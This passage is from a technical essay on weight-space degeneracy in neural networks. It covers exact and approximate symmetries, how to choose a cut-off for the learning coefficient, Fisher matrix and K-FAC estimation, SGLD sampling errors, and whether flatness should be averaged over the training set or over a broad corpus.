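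Attention heads have the same freedom. If two heads in a layer attend to the same positions throughout the training set, one can mix their value vectors and undo the mixing in their output matrices without changing any output on that set. For heads of width 128, this adds 2 × 128² = 32,768 directions to the exact ones. Moving along these added directions can change the output on texts where the two heads attend to different positions. If the heads attended to the same positions on every possible text, the added directions would be exact too.

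Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect their list to be complete, and Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick describe a case it omits. If two neurons in consecutive layers never fire together, the weight between them has no effect, because at least one factor of its gradient is zero on every input. Each neuron may still fire often, so the activations and the output gradients can both span all their dimensions.

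Since unchanged training outputs mean an unchanged training loss, both definitions also agree about these freedoms when they use the training set.

### Smooth networks and continuous inputs

In networks built from functions such as tanh and GELU, a data-dependent degeneracy can't be exact over a continuous range of inputs. These functions are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, so the network's outputs are too.

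Suppose two settings of the weights give the same output for every x between 0 and 1, and let D(x) be the difference between their outputs. D and all its derivatives are zero on this interval and, by continuity, at the endpoint x = 1. The Taylor series of D around x = 1 is therefore zero, so D is also zero a little beyond that point. The same argument applies at any later endpoint, so D is zero everywhere. With several inputs, the argument works along straight lines that start in the region where the outputs agree.

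(Having derivatives of every order is not enough. The function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and zero otherwise has them all, yet it is constant on half the line.)

In an analytic network, then, any weight change that preserves the outputs on an open set of inputs is an exact symmetry. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) notes that for almost all weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer, the only exact symmetries are swapping hidden units and flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. No continuous weight change leaves such a network's outputs exactly the same over an interval of inputs, but some can leave them nearly the same. For x between −1 and 1, the functions 100 tanh(0.01x) and 50 tanh(0.02x) differ by at most 0.0001, because tanh is almost linear near zero, but at x = 100 their values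 are about 76 and 48.

The argument does not apply to ReLU networks because ReLU is not analytic at zero. For example, ReLU(x − 5) is zero on the whole interval up to x = 5 and positive beyond it. The argument also does not apply to finite datasets, even with tanh, because a finite set of points contains no interval.

Language models also take discrete inputs. The small language model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite. The analytic argument therefore doesn't rule out exact data-dependent degeneracy in this model, even though its nonlinearity is smooth.

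A shortage of data is unlikely to cause much data-dependent degeneracy. The model computes its 50,277 scores at each position from a final vector of 768 numbers, so each position supplies at most 768 independent gradients for the non-embedding weights. About 36,500 positions could supply as many gradients as there are non-embedding weights, and a training corpus contains far more positions than that. Apart from the exact symmetries, any freedom left on the full corpus would have to come from structure in the network, such as missing dimensions in the activations or heads that attend alike. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the activations of real networks never to lack a dimension exactly, and they don't expect exact synchronization to be common. Most data-dependent degeneracy in a trained language model is therefore probably approximate, and its amount depends on how large a change one ignores.

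## How small a change counts as no change

If the loss or the outputs had to stay exactly the same, few degeneracies would remain besides the exact symmetries. Networks would also count as different when they differed by less than the rounding error in their own arithmetic. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their small language model partly in a 16-bit format that rounds each number by up to 0.4%. Changing every weight by less than this would alter the outputs slightly, but probably not much more than the rounding did.

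In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues choose a nonzero ε for another reason. The learning coefficient takes the limit ε → 0, which applies to a learner with infinite data, but real training stops after a finite number of steps and leaves noise that nobody needs to interpret.

### The learning coefficient at a finite cut-off

As before, V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. The learning coefficient at cut-off ε is

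λ(ε) = ε d ln V/dε,

the slope of ln V against ln ε at the chosen ε. The effective parameter count is 2λ(ε), with the volume measured by the behavioural loss. With r relevant weights and a quadratic loss, it equals r at every small cut-off. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network with all the redundancy removed would need this many parameters to reproduce the behaviour up to ε.

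Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, with one weight w and a small constant c. This is the behavioural loss of a network that has outputs cw and w² on its only input and whose training ended at w = 0. The weights that pass form an interval from −w to w, where c²w² + w⁴ = ε at the edge. Since V = 2w, differentiating gives

λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

For c = 0.1, the values are:

| Cut-off ε | w at the edge | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
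|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

At the largest cut-off the quadratic term supplies less than a tenth of the loss at the edge, so the coefficient is close to the ¼ of a pure fourth power. At the smallest it supplies almost all of it. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, or 0.0002, so the change comes at a loss near c⁴. The 2024 paper puts it near c to the power ¼, which is a slip. For c = 0.1 that would be 0.56, and every row of the table should then show a coefficient of about ½. (The paper also gives the volume at small ε as 2√ε/c² instead of 2√ε/c, which doesn't affect the exponent.)

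An effective count of 0.52 means that the volume shrinks about as fast as it would for half a quadratic weight, although the number doesn't count anything in particular.

The cut-off here applies to all the weights together. Testing directions one at a time is more lenient. If a step along each of 1,000 eigenvectors of the Hessian passes because it raises a quadratic loss by only 0.0001, taking all the steps at once still raises the loss by 0.1.

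### One cut-off under two definitions

A cut-off in nats can limit either the KL divergence or the change in loss, so a definition must also state which. The earlier two-token network predicts 0.8 for a token whose true frequency is 0.5. The table shows how far the predicted probability can rise before the KL divergence or the change in loss reaches the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Allowed rise, KL divergence | Allowed rise, loss |
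|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.0052 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.000053 |

KL divergence is quadratic in small output changes, while the residual term in the loss is linear. Making the cut-off a hundred times smaller therefore shrinks the allowed output change about tenfold under KL divergence but a hundredfold under the loss.

Lowering the probability reduces the loss, so a loss-based test also needs a rule for whether decreases in loss count as changes. If the test limits only increases, a cut-off of 0.01 allows every probability from 0.195 to 0.805.

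When training stops before a minimum, the loss has a slope at the trained weights, but the KL divergence does not. If that slope is 0.1 and both curvatures are 1, a step of 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.001 and the KL divergence by 0.00005.

### What a gap in nats is worth

The modular addition network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a cut-off of 0.001 nats would be roughly 4,000 times its loss. In a language model, a rise of 0.001 nats in loss would be hard to notice.

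KL divergence has a natural scale. Suppose someone reads text generated by the original network and tries to work out whether it came from the original or the changed network. On average, each token adds the KL divergence to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the original. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 300 tokens at 0.01 nats per token and about 30,000 at 0.0001.

Interpretability researchers have often scored a change in loss as a percentage, where 100% means the original loss and 0% means the loss when a layer's activations are set to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explain why this can mislead. They replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with an approximation built from a small number of learned features, and the approximation scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activations raises the loss so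 much that even a poor approximation gets a high score. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, an approximation that scored 98.2% would still raise it by 0.18 nats.

Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the altered GPT-4. They found that it would take 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied this measure, called pretraining compute recovered, to their decomposition of the small language model. They found the point in training at which the original model had the same validation loss as the altered model. The table gives their figures and the share of the original model's improvement over uniform guessing that each version keeps.

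| Pieces of the weights used | Validation loss | Improvement over guessing kept | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Those with estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
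| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The first 0.01 nats cost 17.6% of the compute, or 17,600 of the 100,000 training steps. The last 0.03 nats, from 2.99 to 3.02, cost only 1.4%. Late in training, a great deal of computation goes into a small improvement, and a cut-off that looks negligible in nats can discard it. (The losses are rounded, so the first gap could be anything up to 0.02.)

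These percentages depend on the training curve used for comparison. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, fell to a tenth of its peak over the run. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) found in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* that lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the loss by an amount that varies with model size, data and training settings. A model partway along the curve has not had the full reduction. A separate run of the same model, planned to finish after 26.9% of the compute, would probably reach a loss below 2.84, so matching the altered model would take less than 26.9%. Reading the equivalent compute off a single curve therefore makes the decomposition look better than it should.

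Letting the model's size vary as well changes the figures again. Ajroldi and colleagues estimate the lowest loss achievable with compute C as

1.030 + 60.894 C^(−0.084).

For losses of 2.72 and 2.84, compared with 2.71, this formula gives 93% and 41% instead of 82.4% and 26.9%. Their training text was different, so these numbers are only illustrative. The formula also implies that a rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to a larger cut in training compute for a better model, 11.5% at a loss of 2.00 compared with 6.8% at 2.71.

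A compute equivalent expresses well how much performance a change of weights has destroyed. But it is calculated from the loss, so it doesn't test whether the outputs are the same. The earlier network that swapped its predictions of 0.8 and 0.5 would recover 100% of its compute, even though its outputs changed.

One could instead compare the altered model's KL divergence from the original model with the divergences of earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) from the original. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured divergences between checkpoints of the Pythia models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint grew roughly as the number of steps since that checkpoint raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the model. Ten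 times as many steps would multiply the divergence by only 1.4 to 2.1. A small error in the divergence would therefore become a large error in the number of steps, so the divergence is a poor measure of training compute.

### Variation between training seeds

The 2024 paper suggests that a suitable cut-off may be about the size of the variance between models trained on the same task with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the initial weights and the order of the data. This is attractive because it bases the cut-off on the noise in training itself.

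This gives a strict cut-off for the loss. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model with about 50 million weights on six billion tokens with five seeds. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0027 nats, and only a small part of that came from the limited amount of validation text. Higher learning rates or smaller batches made the variation between seeds up to three times as large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a model with 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens.

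For the outputs, it gives a much looser one. Kishino and colleagues estimate the KL divergence between 410-million-weight Pythia models trained from different seeds at about 0.1 bits per byte of text. If a token averages between three and a half and four bytes, that is roughly a quarter of a nat per token, nearly a hundred times the 0.0027 found for the loss. The two figures come from different models and training data, but a gap this large isn't surprising. If two networks' errors are small and unrelated, the KL divergence between the networks is about twice the divergence of either one from the true frequencies, even when their losses are identical.

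Kishino and colleagues infer the divergence from differences in the models' log-likelihoods for whole texts, without comparing the full lists of probabilities at each token, so their absolute figures need some caution. By the same method, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits typically produces a divergence of 0.44 bits per byte, more than four times the divergence between seeds. That is surprisingly large for a procedure engineers usually consider nearly harmless, though the two comparisons used different models.

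*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the full lists of next-token probabilities, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. Between about training steps 256 and 2,000, models with different seeds became less alike even though their losses kept falling. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. On infrequent tokens, the models differed more at the end of training than at the start.

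Networks trained from different seeds therefore differ in what they have learned, as well as in leftover noise. An output cut-off set at the size of these differences could treat replacing one network's predictions for rare words with another's as no change.

For the small language model, "within the variation between seeds" would clearly be a lenient standard for the outputs but a strict one for the loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened pieces at random in a random subset of its weight matrices, the average KL divergence from the original was 0.24 nats, about the same as the rough figure for different seeds. The random weakening in the table raised the loss by 0.13 nats, or 48 times Ajroldi and colleagues' standard deviation. These comparisons are approximate because the tests are not identical and the seed figures come from other models.

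The loss-based threshold of 0.0027 nats makes sense for comparing training methods, since a smaller difference could be due to chance. It is less relevant to a change in one trained network, because running the original and changed versions on the same text can reveal much smaller differences. Whether those differences matter depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Using a range of cut-offs

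Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of cut-off an open problem and advise fitting it to the question being studied. Another option is to vary the cut-off and report how the answer changes. For the learning coefficient, Chen and Murfet point to the estimator's inverse temperature, which sets how strongly its sampling avoids higher-loss weights. Raising the inverse temperature has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off, and rarer pairs of adjacent tokens begin to contribute to the estimate. In their theory, the strength of such a pattern is the square root of its probability, so a pair with probability 1 in 10,000 has a strength of 0.01. Even a low cut-off on the average change can miss patterns that are rare enough.

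*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses the volume itself, instead of its rate of change, and considers the full range of cut-offs. For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, it estimates a probability of one in 10 to the power 360 million that randomly initialized weights fall in the region around the trained weights where the KL divergence is within 0.01 nats. If the divergence is roughly quadratic, λ is at most half the number of weights, so lowering the cut-off tenfold adds at most about 15 million to that exponent, or 4%. The exponent is therefore far less sensitive to the cut-off than the effective parameter count of the toy network, which nearly doubled over the range in the table. Still, a 4% change could exceed the difference between two networks a researcher wants to compare.

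Reporting the effective parameter count at a range of cut-offs helps most if the count stays nearly constant over part of that range. In the toy example, λ is close to ¼ well above a loss of c⁴ and close to ½ well below it, so the exact cut-off hardly matters in either region. A trained network may have no such region. If its curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10⁻⁸, each tenfold reduction in the cut-off would add roughly another eighth of the directions, and no cut-off would stand out as the right one.

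## Estimating the two kinds of flatness in a trained network

Nobody can write out the Hessian or the Fisher matrix of a language model, or measure a volume in 67 million dimensions directly. Checking one direction at a time is easy, however. To find the curvature of the KL divergence along a direction v, run the original network and a copy with weights θ* + tv on the same text, average the KL divergence between their predictions, and multiply by 2/t². For the training loss, the slope at θ* has to cancel out, so one steps both ways and computes

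[L(θ* + tv) + L(θ* − tv) − 2L(θ*)] / t².

Finding the flat directions is harder, because a random direction mixes steep and flat ones. Suppose 1% of a large network's eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of 1 and the rest have 0. Almost every random direction then has a curvature close to 0.01, so you would find no flat direction by testing random ones, even though 99% of the eigenvectors are flat.

### Sampling the Fisher matrix

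The formula for F sums one term for every token in the vocabulary, so computing it exactly for the small language model would take 50,277 gradients at each position. We can instead estimate F by drawing one token at each position from the model's own predicted probabilities and backpropagating to find the gradient g of that token's log-probability with respect to the weights. Since token i is drawn with probability p*(i), the average of ggᵀ over many positions approaches F.

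Take a network that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens and whose only weight is the score of the first. Raising the weight changes the log-probability of the first token at a rate of 0.2 and that of the second at a rate of −0.8. The squares are 0.04 and 0.64, and sampling from the model gives an average of

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16,

which is the curvature of the KL divergence.

In this example, using the most probable token instead of a random one would always give 0.04, a quarter of the right value. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* notes that some programs do this, and that with squared error the result is always zero. The paper also points out that drawing many answers for the same input is wasteful, because most of the computation goes into the derivatives of the scores, which don't depend on the answer drawn. For a network with few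 outputs, it recommends computing those derivatives once and averaging over the answers exactly. With 50,277 outputs, running the model on more text is probably a better use of the computation.

### The empirical Fisher

If the program backpropagates from the actual next tokens in the text, it estimates the empirical Fisher instead. The squares 0.04 and 0.64 are then weighted by the true frequencies of the two tokens. The score here is linear in the weight, so the curvature of the training loss equals F for any data.

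| True frequency of the first token | Fisher matrix | Curvature of the loss | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

With squared error the mismatch can be even greater, because the empirical Fisher multiplies each product of output gradients by the squared error on that example. For example, the network with output θ² has a slope of 2 at θ = 1, so F is 4 when the loss is half the squared error. If the correct output is 1, the curvature of the loss is also 4, but the empirical Fisher is 0. If the correct output is 3, the curvature is 0 and the empirical Fisher is 16.

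For measuring degeneracy, the false zero is the more dangerous error, because a network that fits its training data perfectly would appear flat in every direction. Language models are less exposed to this because they can't predict text with certainty. With enough data, the empirical Fisher also approaches F if the model's predictions match the true frequencies, but good performance doesn't show that they match. The same paper describes two-class logistic regressions fitted to artificial data. For the models that couldn't represent the true distribution, the empirical Fisher was a poor approximation of F even at the minimum of the loss, although those models reached an accuracy of at least 85%. The model that could represent the true distribution of its data reached only 73%.

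If F has zero curvature along v, no token's log-probability changes to first order, including those of the tokens in the data, so the empirical Fisher is also zero along v. The reverse can fail because most long contexts occur only once in a text, followed by a single token.

(The name causes confusion of its own. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix computed with a sample of inputs and the model's own probabilities, which is the F of the earlier sections.)

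### The Kronecker-factored approximation

Sampling produces gradients, but finding the flat directions also requires eigenvectors. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) made it possible to compute these with K-FAC, an approximation they designed to speed up training.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to give s = Wa, and let g now be the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to s. As before, the gradient with respect to the weight W_ij is gᵢaⱼ. The entry of F for the weights W_ij and W_kl is therefore the average of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

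average(gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average(gᵢgₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ).

The averages form two small matrices, G for the gradients and A for the inputs. They are covariance matrices, except that A is computed without subtracting the mean of the inputs. In the small language model, the exact block of F for a matrix W that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 has about 5.6 trillion entries. A and G together have 10 million, about four times as many as W.

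The eigenvectors are also easy to find. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_G and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ_A, then the direction uvᵀ in the space of W has curvature λ_G λ_A under K-FAC. Decomposing the two small matrices therefore lets us rank 2.4 million directions by curvature.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked directions this way in the language model OLMo-2 7B before deleting the flattest ones. They collected A and G from about 20 million tokens, only for the matrices in the model's fully connected blocks. It isn't clear which Fisher matrix they approximated. They describe the gradients in one place as coming from the loss over the model's distribution and in another as coming from next-token cross-entropy, which is normally computed on the tokens in the data. The name K-FAC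 doesn't show which one they used, because some reimplementations of K-FAC use the empirical Fisher.

### What K-FAC discards

K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, which discards any tendency for particular inputs to occur with particular gradients. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs and sees two equally frequent examples. On one example, a = (1, 0) and g is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on the token drawn. On the other, a = (0, 1) and g is (0, 1) or (0, −1). The weights W₁₂ and W₂₁ have no effect on the predictions to first order, so their exact curvatures are 0. The exact curvatures of W₁₁ and W₂₂ are ½. But A and G are both half the identity matrix, so K-FAC gives all four weights a curvature of ¼.

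Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick identified a weight between two neurons that never fire together as a source of hidden freedom, which K-FAC can miss entirely. K-FAC does detect a missing dimension in the activations or gradients, because A or G then has a zero eigenvalue.

Most versions of K-FAC also ignore interactions between layers, which hides the exact symmetries. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, F has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the curvature is 0 when one weight rises as the other falls and 2 when both rise. If we treat each weight as its own layer and drop the entries that link them, the curvature is 1 in both directions. The same happens with the rescaling of ReLU neurons, the matrices one can insert into attention heads, and neurons that fire together. A K-FAC spectrum without terms between layers therefore can't show how much of this freedom a network has.

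Language models add a complication because attention lets one prediction depend on a layer's output at several positions. Merullo and colleagues sum the products within each position and leave out the products between positions. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes several versions of KFAC and relates each to the curvature matrix it approximates.

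Martens and Grosse call the first of these steps a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They compared the resulting approximation with the exact matrix in a small tanh network trained on digit images, with hidden layers of 20 units, and found that it captured the coarse structure. Leaving out the blocks between layers gave a rather poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good one of its inverse, which is all their training method needs. However, they first damped A and G by adding a positive constant to their eigenvalues. Damping hides differences among the flattest directions, so the result provides little information about them.

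Their experience with training is another reason for caution. Steps computed from K-FAC alone didn't lower the loss unless the damping was very strong, and they warn that strong damping has the side effect of "washing out" the small eigenvalues. They solved the problem by using K-FAC to choose the direction of a step and the exact F to set its length, which takes only one product of F with a vector. Someone looking for output-flat directions could similarly take candidates from K-FAC and measure the KL divergence along each.

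### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

The learning coefficient λ describes a volume, so estimating it requires a different kind of sampling. Suppose one draws weights near θ* with probability proportional to e^(−τr), where r is the rise in loss and τ is a positive number. If the volume with a rise below r is proportional to r^λ, the average rise is

∫ r · r^(λ−1) e^(−τr) dr / ∫ r^(λ−1) e^(−τr) dr = λ/τ.

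Multiplying the average rise in loss by τ therefore gives λ. Lau and colleagues set τ to n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples, τ is about 72,000.

To draw the weights, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. From weights w, each step moves by

−(η/2) [ τ∇L(w) + γ(w − θ*) ] + noise,

where η is the step size and the noise on each weight has variance η. The term with γ is a penalty that pulls the weights back towards θ*. The program computes the gradient on a small batch of data, discards an initial stretch of steps, and averages the loss over the rest.

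The average rise in loss, λ/τ, also shows which cut-off the estimate applies to. If λ were 100,000, samples drawn with τ = 72,000 would have an average loss about 1.4 nats above the original, far too much to count as no change. Keeping the average rise to 0.01 nats would require a τ of 10 million.

### Errors from the sampler's settings

For a single weight x with loss ½μx², one can work out the sampler's answer exactly. If the gradients are exact and the run is long, the estimate is

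½ · τμ / [ k(1 − ηk/4) ], with k = τμ + γ.

The right answer is ½ for every positive curvature μ. The table uses τ = 1,000, γ = 1 and η = 0.001.

| Curvature μ | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The steps are too long for the steepest weights, which overshoot and contribute too much to the total. For curvatures of about 4 and above, the sampler diverges. The flattest weights contribute too little, because the penalty confines them more than the loss does. They also take longest to settle, about 1,800 steps in the last row compared with two for μ = 1. In a network with many weights, these errors can partly cancel, so the settings can be wrong even when the total is stable and plausible.

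Lakkapragada tuned the settings for stability and used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 in different experiments. The penalty may explain much of the shortfall in the polynomial tests, which had 500 data points and γ = 1. For a rough calculation, we can treat each coefficient separately and assume evenly spread inputs and the standard τ. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the sampler would already count the coefficient of x² at half its proper value. If they lie between −1 and 1, the count would fall to half only at about x⁴⁰.

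The method can also diverge when the loss isn't quadratic. With the loss x⁴ and no penalty, a step without noise takes x to x(1 − 2ητx²). Once |x| exceeds 1/√(ητ), each such step moves x further from zero, and the noise will sooner or later push x that far. *From Global to Local* reviews theorems showing that the basic version of the method, with exact gradients, diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast for any N above 1. The usual convergence guarantees assume that the gradient doesn't grow this fast.

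The samplers still often work in practice. The same paper reports tests of five of them on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which mathematicians have calculated the learning coefficient. The most accurate one used RMSProp, which adjusts each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradients. This fits the errors in the table, since no single step size suits both steep and flat weights. Networks with nonlinear operations usually have no known value to check the estimates against. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calibrate their estimates for an image classifier, and advise comparing networks that differ in only one respect, such as batch size.

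### Replacing the loss with the behavioural loss

When training stops before a minimum, the sampler moves downhill, and the average loss can fall below its starting value, which makes the estimate negative. The table gives estimates for the earlier network with loss x², whose training stopped at x = 0.1, using τ = 1,000 and steps short enough to add no error. The correct value is again ½.

| Penalty γ | Estimate from the training loss | Estimate from the behavioural loss |
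|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.5 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | −8.6 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | −0.38 | 0.01 |

A stronger penalty brings the estimate from the training loss closer to zero, but never to ½. The estimate from the behavioural loss is correct if the penalty is weak.

Using the KL divergence also makes the sampling less noisy. At θ*, its gradient is zero on every input, so every small batch gives the correct gradient there. The gradients of the training loss only average to zero at a minimum, so the gradient on a small batch is usually nonzero. The loss also varies with how hard a batch is to predict, and the estimate of λ multiplies this variation by τ. With τ = 72,000, an error of 0.001 nats in the average loss changes the estimate by 72. Subtracting the original network's loss on the same batch can reduce that error, but the KL divergence already compares the two networks at every position.

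Estimating output-based flatness requires running the original network alongside the changed one or storing its predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,277, storing predictions for a million positions would take about 50 billion numbers. Running the original network needs no backpropagation, so it adds roughly a third to the computation in each step.

Changing the loss doesn't resolve the conflict over the penalty, which was severe in the billion-weight model that Ji and colleagues studied. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02 and the sampler should move flat weights by no more than that, γ must be at least 2,500. With τ = 72,000, any direction with a curvature below about 0.035 then counts for less than half of its proper value, and nearly all directions in a model of that size probably fall below this. Raising τ would help, but it would also lower the cut-off and require shorter steps.

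### Computing cost

Estimating either kind of flatness takes little computation compared with training a language model. Lau and colleagues estimate that drawing each sample takes roughly as much computation as one training step. A run of 2,000 steps, with 32 texts of 512 tokens in each batch, would process 33 million tokens, compared with the 20 million from which Merullo and colleagues computed A and G. Martens and Grosse found that one extra backward pass per batch was enough for a good estimate of G.

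K-FAC gives a ranked list of directions for about as much computation as the sampler needs to give a single number. But the sampler can detect changes in the loss that have no second-order term. For the network with output θ², the Fisher matrix is zero at θ = 0, so the weight would appear completely free under K-FAC, whereas a well-tuned sampler would return a coefficient of about ¼.

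## Averaging over the training set or over a broad corpus

Every estimate of flatness described so far is an average over some text, and can change if the text changes. A direction in weight space may be output-flat on news articles but steep on computer code. Degeneracy therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the weights, and researchers disagree about which distribution to use.

### What happens when the data grow

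Write F_x for the Fisher matrix computed on a single input x, and q(x) for the share of the data that x makes up. The Fisher matrix F of the whole dataset is the average of these matrices, so for any direction v

vᵀFv = Σ q(x) vᵀF_x v.

Each vᵀF_x v is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the terms can't cancel when summed. This means v has zero curvature on a dataset exactly when it has zero curvature on every input in it. A new input can therefore remove directions from the flat set but never add any. The same argument works for steps of any size, with the KL divergence in place of the curvature.

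The linear model with three weights shows both outcomes. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) leave one direction free. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) changes nothing, because the outputs on the first two inputs already determine the output on it. Adding (0, 0, 1) removes the free direction.

Adding data can't lower the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss either. If the old data make up a share s of the enlarged dataset, the new behavioural loss is at least s times the old one. The region where the new loss is below ε therefore lies inside the region where the old loss is below ε/s. Dividing ε by the constant s doesn't change the exponent with which the old region's volume shrinks as ε goes to zero, so the new region's volume shrinks at least as fast.

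The training loss has no such guarantee. The earlier network has one weight w and outputs cos w and sin w on two inputs, and the correct output is zero for both. Suppose training used only the second input and ended at w = 0.

| Data | Training loss | Its coefficient | Behavioural loss | Its coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second input | sin²w | ½ | sin²w | ½ |
| Both inputs | ½ | 0 | 1 − cos w | ½ |

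On the second input alone, any small change in w raises the loss. With both inputs, any decrease in loss on one exactly offsets an increase on the other. The loss-flat set therefore grows from a single point (near w = 0) to the whole line, but the behavioural loss still depends on w.

Test scores can hide changes in the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares language models with compressed versions of themselves and counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. If 50 answers out of 1,000 flip in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers changed. The paper finds that KL divergence correlates well with the number of flips.

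However, the proof about adding data requires the curvature to be exactly zero. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 0.01 on English prose and zero on computer code. In a mixture of one part prose and nine parts code, its curvature is 0.001. With a cut-off of 0.005, adding the code makes the direction output-flat, because averaging dilutes the curvature on prose without any cancellation.

### A mechanism used on one token in a million

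Dilution matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose some weights affect only one token in a million, and removing them raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, enough to lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to about 0.006. The average loss over the corpus rises by only 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats.

| Text | Share of tokens that use the mechanism | Average change in nats |
|---|---|---|
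| Whole corpus | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000005 |
| Documents on one relevant subject | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Only the tokens that use it | all | 5 |

The figure for the whole corpus is about 540 times smaller than the variation in loss that Ajroldi and colleagues found between training seeds. If such mechanisms affect different tokens, one could delete 20 of them together with a cut-off of 0.0001 nats, or 2,000 with a cut-off of 0.01 nats.

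A small sample may miss a mechanism that the model uses on only one token in a million. A million tokens drawn at random have a 37% chance of containing no use of it. The 20 million tokens from which Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature would contain about 20 uses, but the average curvature would still be a millionth of the curvature on the tokens that use the mechanism. A ranking by average curvature would therefore put the mechanism close to directions that do nothing. Directions used to recall memorized passages can rank low for the same reason.

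A loss-based test can miss the mechanism completely, because an improvement of 0.000005 nats per token on other tokens, far too small to notice, cancels the entire increase in loss from removing it. With KL divergence, one can still detect the effect by examining individual tokens instead of the average, or by testing on the worst input.

### The case for the training set

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the main reason for using the training set: gradient descent "etches" a network's mechanisms into its weights. They look for a decomposition of the weights that needs as few components as possible to reproduce the network's behaviour on its training distribution. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They expect a single direction in weight space to hold this fact, even if it involves neurons in several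 layers. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, but removing the direction should have no effect on other inputs.

Inputs that never occurred in training contributed nothing to the gradient, so the network's behavior on them is a by-product of what it learned from other inputs. A model trained only on English still makes predictions when given a Korean sentence, but these may be close to arbitrary. If the test corpus includes Korean, a researcher may spend time explaining a computation that training never selected.

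The link with learning theory also depends on this choice. A coefficient computed on a corpus other than the training set may be informative, but the free-energy formula no longer implies that learning favours solutions with a low coefficient.

A language model's training set is itself a broad corpus, so the two choices often differ more in how frequently each kind of text occurs than in which kinds occur. They can still give different results when the other corpus comes from the same sources. For example, a weight that stores one training passage word for word affects the model's output on that passage but may be output-flat on every text the model hasn't seen.

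### The case for a broad corpus

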